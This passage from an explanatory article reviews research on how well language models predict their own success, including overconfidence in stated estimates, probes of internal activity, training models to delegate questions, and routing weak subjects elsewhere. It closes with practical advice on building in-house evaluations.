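| Judge whether an answer from the test was true | Well, but overconfident near 0% and 100% |
| Judge whether its own answer was true, with no examples | Poorly, with most estimates near 50% |
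| The same, after 20 examples | Reasonably well |
| Predict whether it knew the answer, after special training on trivia | Very well on trivia, often poorly on other tasks |

Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers supplied by the test, probably because a model's wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible. They did better when shown several of their own attempts, especially when the answers were short. For example, if a model asked for the third American president has answered Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, the list is a reason to doubt Monroe.

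The last row of the table is closest to an estimate made in advance. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, for example, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The trained model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, but 0.69 on short Python programs and 0.61 on completing stories. Training on arithmetic, programs and stories as well raised the AUROC to 0.88 on programs and 0.85 on stories. On school mathematics, which neither round of training included, it rose from 0.62 to 0.75.

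Typing "How confident are you?" into a chatbot is not one of the formats that worked. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to answer almost that question with a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea. They also found that a version trained as a helpful assistant was badly calibrated until they adjusted its probabilities. The models people use today have had much more training of that kind, so the 2022 result is weak evidence about the percentages they give.

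### Estimates before the work starts

In the first of three experiments, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models for the percentage chance that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They told each model to reply with only a number and warned it that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". Every model was still overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so a user in 2025 couldn't assume that a better model would give better estimates. Most Claude models were also worse than several of the others at telling which tasks they would solve, although the gap was smaller for newer ones.

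Overconfidence also depends on how hard the tasks are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from 2025 and earlier state their confidence with each answer. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, and nearly all were underconfident on easier ones about science and reading.

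Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year range, the models tended to be underconfident.

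| Models | Average confidence | Average real probability | Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 points |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 7.3 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, one of the six | 79.8% | 53.0% | 10.0 points |

Here, a 10-point increase in difficulty means that the best possible guess is 10 percentage points less likely to be right. A model that always states the same confidence becomes 10 points more overconfident with each such increase, and Claude 3 Haiku came very close to that. Any model whose confidence follows difficulty only loosely will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so the pattern can be explained without a bias towards optimism.

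The overconfidence a model shows on difficult programming is therefore the wrong correction to apply to its estimate for writing an easy letter. The reasoning models' good results on LifeEval may not carry over to other work either, because LifeEval is a probability problem, which a model can partly calculate, and few jobs are like that.

The wording of the instructions can also change a model's stated confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that three older models stated different levels of confidence depending on whether they were told to answer as an expert or as a layman, although their accuracy stayed the same. Telling a chatbot to act as a senior engineer may therefore raise its estimates of success without improving its engineering.

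### Accepting or declining a job

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct short program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. Each time, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

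To make the odds even, the researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with a 50% chance of getting either kind. (They adjusted the set slightly for two models released later.) The average profit per contract is then

profit = $0.50 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

| Behaviour | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Average profit per contract |
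|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Some ability to tell them apart (invented example) | 80% | 40% | $0.20 |
| Perfect self-knowledge | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

An overconfident model that accepts every contract breaks even here, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. If the tasks were harder and the overconfident model succeeded at only 35% of them, it would lose an average of 30 cents per contract.

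GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It could already tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones to some extent, and it did not get better at this, but it earned nothing from the ability until it started declining contracts.

The models' decisions were sensible given their estimates of success. Each model accepted nearly all contracts for which its estimate was above some cut-off and declined nearly all the others, and the models were somewhat risk-averse. But their estimates were too high. All the models still predicted an average success rate above 50% after failing about half of the tasks in the record they were shown.

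The experiment was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because it left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model could therefore do well just by predicting which programs are hard for language models in general, so Sonnet's profit is not evidence of privileged access.

#### Declining to answer a factual question

AA-Omniscience, the factual test from Artificial Analysis, similarly lets models answer a question or say that they don't know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The example below uses three invented models, each given 100 questions.

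| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 29% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B is safer to use because it often declines to answer when it doesn't know. C's hallucination rate is twice B's, but C is still much less likely to give a wrong answer because it knows much more. The hallucination rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, and it is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is false. Estimating that chance also requires the model's accuracy.

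A developer can move a model along this trade-off without improving its self-knowledge. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, as one would expect if it simply guessed more often.

### Estimates during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's estimates improve as it learns more about a task, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the model that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, rather than success at the task.

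All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest at the tasks. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

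Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found nearly the opposite trend. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Opus's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, then 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%.

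This drop in confidence did not help identify failures. Opus's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 in attempts that failed. Stopping jobs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones. The two studies used different models, and only one asked the agent doing the work for the estimate, so it is unclear why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Neither study supports treating a change in confidence halfway through a job as a reliable warning.

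### Estimates after the work is finished

Kaddour and colleagues also had an agent review each finished patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. The average estimates were 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but the patches passed the tests 35%, 22% and 27% of the time, respectively.

For comparison, other agents made estimates before the work began, and could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. A third group reviewed the finished patch and was told to look for bugs first. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points and includes 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC where the study reports them.

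| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

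Most of the intervals include 0.5, the value expected from chance, so for most of these combinations the study can't rule out that the estimates were no better than chance. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could differ very little from one task to another.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it. With as few as 22 successes per model, this could easily be luck. If the timing made no difference, all three would still do better beforehand about one time in eight, and probably more often because they attempted the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch distracts the reviewer by looking plausible. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the first agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it didn't know. The reviewer saw a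 tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

#### Asking for bugs first

Normally, the reviewing agent had to judge whether the patch was correct. In the bug-finding version, it had to look for problems first, such as unusual cases the patch didn't handle, and then estimate the chance of success. One patch that failed, written for the website Open Library, added an identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer judged this sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

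This approach reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but 20 to 40 points remained. The lower estimates don't always mean that the model had found real bugs. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so a user could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Larger drops for bad patches are desirable, but neither difference was statistically significant. The review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, which is cheap if it prevents even a few bad patches from reaching users.

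Asking a different company's model to do the review isn't an obvious solution. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches passed more often in the main experiment, so both models may have rated them higher because they were better, not because GPT favoured its own work.

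Agreement between models is weak evidence too. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, mostly that the attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

#### How faulty tests affect these results

Both studies of long tasks count a patch as a failure if it fails the benchmark's tests. But OpenAI's audits found that many tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro reject correct patches, so some estimates that look overconfident may have been right.

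To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were impossible to pass, in line with OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro as a whole. GPT's 35 successes would then all come from the other 70 tasks, so its success rate on those would be 50%. If its average estimate on those tasks was also 73%, it was overconfident by 23 points instead of 38. Under the same assumptions, Gemini would be overconfident by 46 points and Claude by 22.

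The true correction is probably smaller, since models pass some broken tasks. If success means a patch that a project would accept, overconfidence could be worse than the studies report, because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Faulty tests also make discrimination look worse, since a model gets no credit for correctly giving a good patch a high estimate if the patch fails the test.

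### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, so a model's estimate could be poor and still be as good as a colleague's. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies. In the first study, 502 Americans and two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, predicted the winners of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

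| | Predictions that were right | Estimate | Average size of the weekly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's weekly error was about as small as it could be, because with only 12 to 16 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by about 10 points through luck. But the study tested ChatGPT for only nine weeks, and football may be an unusually easy case for a chatbot, because the teams' records show who the favourites are and a model can learn from its training text how often favourites win.

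Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, did much worse at a drawing game similar to Pictionary. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, Bittel reports that Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches but recognised fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated it had got 14 right. GPT-4 recognised an average of 12.5, about as many as people did.

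The article's claim that only people adjusted their expectations after doing a task doesn't hold for every task and model. In the fourth study, which used factual questions, the Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the task, while people's did not. A chatbot's skill at judging itself seems to vary between tasks as much as its other skills do.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, is less favourable to the models. It tested 18 models and 36 people (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students). The best model did slightly better than the people overall, but most models were well behind them in metacognition, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. The metacognition score combines calibration on very hard questions with two other tests, one of them a questionnaire about the respondent's own thinking, so a low score doesn't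 necessarily mean that a model estimates its success poorly. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Knowing when a tool is needed

A model with access to tools also has to judge whether it can do a task without them. If someone asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, it should look up only the weather. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this judgment in 18 models with KAware, a set of 1,076 tasks that need tools throughout, in part, or not at all. Each model first stated which tools a task required, without being able to use them. Separately, it did the task and was free to use any tools.

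Every model scored above 96% at recognising tasks that needed tools. The table shows results for the 398 tasks that, according to the researchers, needed none.

| Model | Said that no tool was needed | Used no tool | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 59% |
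| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 83% |

Stated judgment often did not match behaviour. On 45% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 correctly answered that it needed no tool but then used one. Asking a model whether it needs to search the web is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will do so.

The last column casts doubt on the researchers' view that the extra tool use is a failure of self-awareness. The models that used tools the most also completed more of the tasks, so the tools may have helped. Whether a task "needs" a tool also depends on the model, but KAware applies the same criteria to every model, such as whether the task involves current data or heavy calculation. A model that uses a calculator because it makes arithmetic mistakes would lose points, even though that choice reflects its actual limits.

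GPT-5's apparent self-awareness, the highest in the table, may only reflect a tendency not to use tools. On tasks that required tools, its tool-use score was 81%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 96% for Claude. Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 to generate and carry out the tasks, which they acknowledge could have biased its results. For most users, a model that uses tools too readily is usually the safer choice, because an unnecessary search takes a few seconds, while skipping a necessary one can lead to an invented answer.

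## Making a model's self-assessment more useful

Asking a model to look for bugs before it judged its own patch made its estimates less inflated, but didn't clearly help it tell good patches from bad ones. Other remedies also tend to improve either calibration or discrimination rather than both. The easiest need only a record of past work, while the hardest involve retraining the model or giving part of its work to someone else.

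### Correcting estimates from a record

Suppose a user has noted a model's estimate before each of 80 jobs and then whether the job succeeded.

| Model's estimate | Jobs | Successes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The model succeeded at half the jobs that it gave a 90% chance of success, so a user can recalibrate by reading its next 90% as 50%. The model's estimates average 75% and its success rate is 39%, so it is overconfident by 36 points. Recalibrating the estimates lowers their average to 39%, which removes the overconfidence on these jobs.

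The correction can change what the user should do. If a failed job costs $100 to fix and checking a job costs $20, an estimated 90% chance of success means an expected loss of $10 without a check, so checking isn't worth it. At 50%, the expected loss is $50, so checking is worth it.

However, the correction doesn't change the ranking. A job rated 90% still comes ahead of one rated 70%, and the AUROC stays at 0.64. The user now knows that about half of the jobs rated 90% will fail, but can't tell which ones.

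Keeping separate records for different kinds of work can also improve the ranking. Suppose a model gives a spreadsheet job and a legal research job the same 90% chance of success. If the user's records show that jobs with that rating succeed 80% of the time for spreadsheets and 30% of the time for legal research, the user can rank the spreadsheet job higher.

Recalibration needs a record of a fair number of jobs. If a model succeeded on 20 out of 40, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The record also applies only to similar work, because overconfidence usually grows with difficulty. A new version of the model may need a new record.

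### Letting the model look up its results

A model with web search can look up a published score instead of guessing. Its answer then comes from a source rather than from self-knowledge, and the score could easily be for an older version of the model or a different effort setting.

A suitable test score can correct the average level of the model's estimates for tasks like those in the test. It improves discrimination only between subjects that have separate scores. If the model relied on the score alone, it would give every question within a subject the same estimate, so its AUROC there would be 0.5, which is chance level.

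The model may also fail to act on the scores. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) showed 16 models their own results by subject, and the models still made about as many mistakes in their weak subjects as before. Users who have the scores can act on them directly by not giving the model tasks in those subjects.

### Comparing several answers

A user can also ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see how often the answers agree. The simplest measure, called self-consistency, is the share of answers that match the most common one. If three of five answers are the same, self-consistency is 60%.

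This ignores how the other answers are distributed. A split of 3–2 and a split of 3–1–1 both score 60%, although the second has more disagreement. Semantic entropy takes this into account by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing

*H* = −Σ *f* log *f*

where *f* is the share of answers in each group. Dividing *H* by the logarithm of the number of answers and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The 3–2 split scores 0.58 and the 3–1–1 split 0.41.

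In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared self-consistency with other ways of deciding whether a model should answer a question itself or pass it to a stronger model. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both decisions, so a model can't do well by always choosing to answer. The last row of the table gives the scores of models they trained to make this decision.

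| Basis of the decision | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, mathematics | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Confidence stated with an answer | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Special training | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Agreement did far better than stated confidence in all four cases. In science, it also did better than special training. Semantic entropy gave almost the same results as counting matches. Using ten answers instead of five helped a little in science but lowered Qwen's score in mathematics to 0.74.

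The science results probably make agreement among a model's answers look more useful than it is. Yang and colleagues counted a science question as within a model's ability if it answered correctly in at least three of five attempts. A model whose answers vary widely can rarely meet that standard, so agreement partly measures the same thing as the target. In mathematics, where one correct attempt out of five was enough, special training did better than agreement.

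Agreement improves discrimination, but an agreement score isn't the probability that the answer is right. A model can repeat a common misconception five times, giving perfect agreement on a wrong answer. The user can recalibrate agreement scores the same way as stated estimates, for example by recording how often answers with 60% agreement are correct.

Five answers cost about five times as much as one, which is acceptable for a short factual question but expensive for a day of programming. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare, and two good essays or programs may differ in almost every line.

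### Reading confidence from internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain a better signal than the confidence it states. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their method is simple:

1. The model reads a trivia question. Before it starts to answer, the researchers record its activations, the numbers that it computes internally, at one layer of the network.
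2. The model answers, and a program marks the answer right or wrong.
3. The researchers average the activations for the questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *w*.
4. For a new question with activations *h*, the score is (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖, where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activations resemble those for questions the model got right.

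They trained these probes only on trivia, then tested them on other kinds of questions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models. For comparison, it includes a predictor that uses only the text of the question and the model's past results on trivia.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Predictor using the text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
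| The country a city is in | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probe was much better than stated confidence on most kinds of question, but none of the methods worked well on GSM8K. These problems take several steps, and a model that has only read the question may not yet have any activity that reflects a mistake in a later step. On simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, did better than its probe, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84.

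Probes take little data or computing power to train. As few as 160 questions gave good results, 2,560 did as well as the full set of nearly 50,000, and training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. However, probes need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell a model through an app or programming interface don't normally let users see.

Cencerrado and colleagues take the probe's advantage over the text predictor as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities. Comparison with a stronger outside predictor makes this less convincing. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe of another model's activations usually did about as well as a probe of the model's own. They could also predict much of the models' success on factual questions from only the names and nouns in each question. The probe may therefore mostly detect how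 well known the people and places in a question are.

This could help users of closed models. They could record which questions the closed model gets right, run the same questions through an open model, and train a probe on the open model's activations to predict those results. This extension is plausible but untested, since both groups of researchers used only open models.

A probe improves discrimination. Its score has no natural scale, so turning it into a probability again requires a record of results.

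### Training a model to judge itself

Yang and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to decide before answering whether to solve a question or delegate it. Without this training, asking a model to decide was of little use. They tested several model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and every model chose to solve more questions than it got right.

To create the training data, they had each model attempt every question five times and labelled the question "solve" or "delegate" based on the results. They compared two kinds of training. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce a given text, either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own short analysis and decision, and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

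The table shows results averaged over the six models. "Ability kept" is accuracy at solving problems after training, as a percentage of accuracy before training.

| Training | Macro-F1, mathematics | Ability kept | Macro-F1, science | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.48 | 34% | 0.39 | 20% |
| Supervised, with the model's own explanation | 0.71 | 88% | 0.61 | 88% |
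| Supervised, with a stronger model's explanation | 0.71 | 91% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

#### Why training can change the ability

A model uses the same parameters to judge whether it can solve a question and to solve it, so training it to judge better can make it worse at solving. The training labels, which record what the model could solve before this training, are then out of date. Suppose a model can solve 70 out of 100 questions and learns to predict all 100 labels correctly. If the training leaves it able to solve only 20 of those 70, it will still claim it can solve all 70 and be wrong about 50 of them.

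Something like this happened to Qwen3-4B on science questions. As label-only training went on, its decisions increasingly matched the old labels, while its accuracy at solving problems collapsed. Yang and colleagues noticed the collapse because they had the trained models attempt the questions again, and if they had checked only against the old labels, the training would have seemed successful.

Reinforcement learning avoided this problem but needed an extra first stage. The method compares 16 responses to the same question, and if the model chooses "solve" in all 16, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Untrained Qwen models chose "solve" almost every time, so Yang and colleagues started with questions on which a model's 16 decisions were mixed. Without this stage, Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 in mathematics was 0.70 instead of 0.80.

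Training can preserve a model's ability without making its judgment good. In a separate comparison, two gentler forms of supervised training left Qwen3-4B's mathematical ability intact, but its macro-F1 was 0.62 with one and 0.75 with the other, compared with 0.85 with reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards any analysis that leads to the right decision, while supervised training also makes the model imitate the wording of an explanation.

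#### What the trained models learned

A model can choose to solve about the right number of questions and still choose the wrong ones. After supervised training with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8%. Its calibration was therefore almost perfect on average, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. If it had claimed that it could solve every question, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

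The reinforcement-trained models also adjusted their choices to the difficulty of the problems. On a new set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest. Some of what the models learned carried over to programming, a subject they had not been trained to judge. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B's macro-F1 on programming rose from 0.36 to 0.64.

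These results could arise if the decisions only reflected how hard each problem is for any language model. To check, Yang and colleagues compared decisions about 722 programming problems with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B. When they controlled for OLMoE's results, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the success of the model that made them. When they controlled for that model's own success instead, the correlation with OLMoE's results was only 0.04 to 0.09.

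This is some evidence of knowledge specific to the model, but the comparison is fairly easy to win because OLMoE is a small model. The average of several stronger models might have predicted Qwen's success much better. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, such an average was the best predictor of a model's accuracy by subject.

The training is useful in practice even if the models learned only which questions are hard in general. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly, and a much larger model answered 86% correctly. When the trained Qwen3-4B chose about 15% of the questions to hand to the larger model, their combined accuracy was 80%. Handing over the same number of questions at random gave 72%.

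This remedy improved both the overall rate and the choice of questions, but it gives a yes or no instead of a probability, and only someone who can retrain the model can use it. Yang and colleagues also tested only short problems with checkable answers, on models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a week of office tasks.

### Sending weak subjects elsewhere

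The last remedy leaves the decision to an outside system. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight areas: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. A model's weak areas were those where its accuracy was below its own median. The models then did two-part tasks, with each part from a different area, under four conditions. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak areas that a model attempted alone and got wrong.

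| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| Outside system routes parts in weak areas away from the model | 0.143 |

Seeing the scores made no significant difference. Wang concludes that models have partial knowledge of their weaknesses but fail to act on it, so developers should rely on outside controls rather than on improving the models' self-knowledge.

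The evidence that models fail to act on information about their own abilities isn't that strong. A model that learns it is right only 40% of the time on spatial questions may still reasonably try one if nobody has told it that a wrong answer is worse than asking for help. Once the models had instructions, the failure rate fell significantly, to 0.514. But Wang did not test the instructions without the scores, so the scores may have contributed nothing even then. Barkan and colleagues, who did state the penalty for failure, found that models' decisions mostly followed from their estimates, which were too high.

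#### Tasks that combine areas

Scores by area are also a poor basis for judging work that needs several skills. If a model is right 70% of the time in each of two areas, and the results are independent, it will get both parts of a combined task right only 49% of the time.

Wang asked models to predict their success on 112 tasks that each combined two areas, covering all 28 pairs. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. Each model's prediction error was also larger on the combined tasks than on single areas, by between 0.434 and 0.758 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. A user who wants an estimate for a combined job should therefore test the whole job, because good estimates for its parts don't give a good estimate for the whole.

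#### How far to trust the figures

*MIRROR* has a single author, who lists no institution, and is inconsistent in places. The text gives the confident failure rate without information as 0.387 to 0.937, but the main results table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. The 16 values in that table average 0.655, not 0.600. The text reports combined-task results for 16 models, but the table with their confidence intervals lists 12.

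Estimates of the improvement also vary. The main result is a 76% reduction in confident failures, but a separate analysis of the same experiment gives 53% with the same definition of a weak area, and 54% and 61% with two other definitions. Technical failures left about 28% of the responses missing, and counting these as wrong gives a reduction of about 56%. Every estimate is a reduction, so the size of the effect is more doubtful than its existence.

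The models are old by late 2026. The only leading commercial model among them is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of the others are versions of Llama. Newer models may respond better to information about their own scores.

#### Whether routing does more than avoid attempts

In one of Wang's comparisons, routing by area reduced the rate of confident failures in weak areas from about two-thirds to zero. That result is guaranteed, because the measure counts only weak areas and the system hands over every task in them, so the models never attempt those tasks. Handing over the same amount of work according to the models' stated confidence left a rate of 31.7%, but that method also handed over some work in strong areas, which the measure doesn't credit. Recalibrating the confidence lowered the rate only slightly, to 30.2%.

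A fairer measure is the share of all the work that ends up correct, including the parts that someone else does. Wang reports this share for different skill levels of whoever takes over. Without routing, 37.3% of the work was correct. The system handed over about half of the work, and one can calculate the result of handing over a random half instead.

| How often whoever takes over is right | No routing | Half handed over at random | Routing by area |
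|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 37.3% | 58.6% | 62.3% |
| 100% | 37.3% | 68.5% | 72.3% |

Choosing by area adds a little under 4 points at every level. The rest of the gain comes from giving half the work to someone who is more often right than the model. Routing therefore has a benefit beyond the errors that abstaining prevents, but most of the gain depends on having good help.

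The figures also imply that the models would have been right on about 30% of the work they gave up and 45% of what they kept. Area scores therefore help somewhat in choosing what to hand over, but within a weak area the system hands over easy and hard questions alike. Handing over a weak area improves accuracy only if whoever takes over is right more than about 30% of the time. In Wang's check of 540 parts, people and tools were right 50.2% of the time, so routing still helped, though about half of their answers were wrong.

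## Testing a model on your own tasks

To correct a model's estimates or send tasks in its weak subjects elsewhere, a team needs a record of how the model has done on similar work. A small team can start one with a few dozen of its own tasks. Official guidance is of limited help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the American standards agency, introduces a draft about automated benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) doesn't cover how to build one's own evaluation or how to interpret the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two people who teach engineers to test AI products, give more practical advice.

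Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a model can answer customers' emails about refunds. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision and the success rates that would settle it.
2. Collect real emails, some at random and some that a model or employee has handled badly.
3. Write a scoring rule and try it on old replies.
4. Choose the model version, harness and effort setting that the shop would actually use.
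5. Ask the model for its chance of success on each email, in a separate conversation from the one in which it writes the reply.
6. Run every task from a clean start.
7. Remove the models' names, shuffle the replies and score them.
8. Keep the tasks and model answers private.
9. Repeat the test when the model, harness or effort setting changes.

### Choosing tasks and a scoring rule

The shop might decide to let the model send replies unchecked if at least 95% are right, use it for drafts if at least 60% are, and otherwise not use it. Writing these thresholds down before the test makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favourite model. The thresholds also determine how many tasks the test needs.

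Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. These tasks are good for checking whether a known weakness is gone, but not for estimating how often the model will succeed in ordinary work, because they are harder than average. Counting the original failures also makes the old model look worse than it is, because some were bad luck and it would pass those tasks on a second try. The team should therefore run the old model on them again, and estimate the everyday success rate from the random emails alone.

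The tasks should include cases where the model should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it used questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from memory. A shop that tests only valid refund requests could end up with a model that refunds everyone.

It is also better to draw tasks from many sources. If ten questions concern the same contract, a model that misreads the contract will probably get several of them wrong, so 30 questions about three contracts provide less evidence than 30 questions about 30 contracts.

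According to Anthropic, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A team should also have at least one answer that passes, to prove the task is possible. Even experienced testers can write flawed tests. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the reference answer to one task was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the marking and some unclear tasks and used a less restrictive harness.

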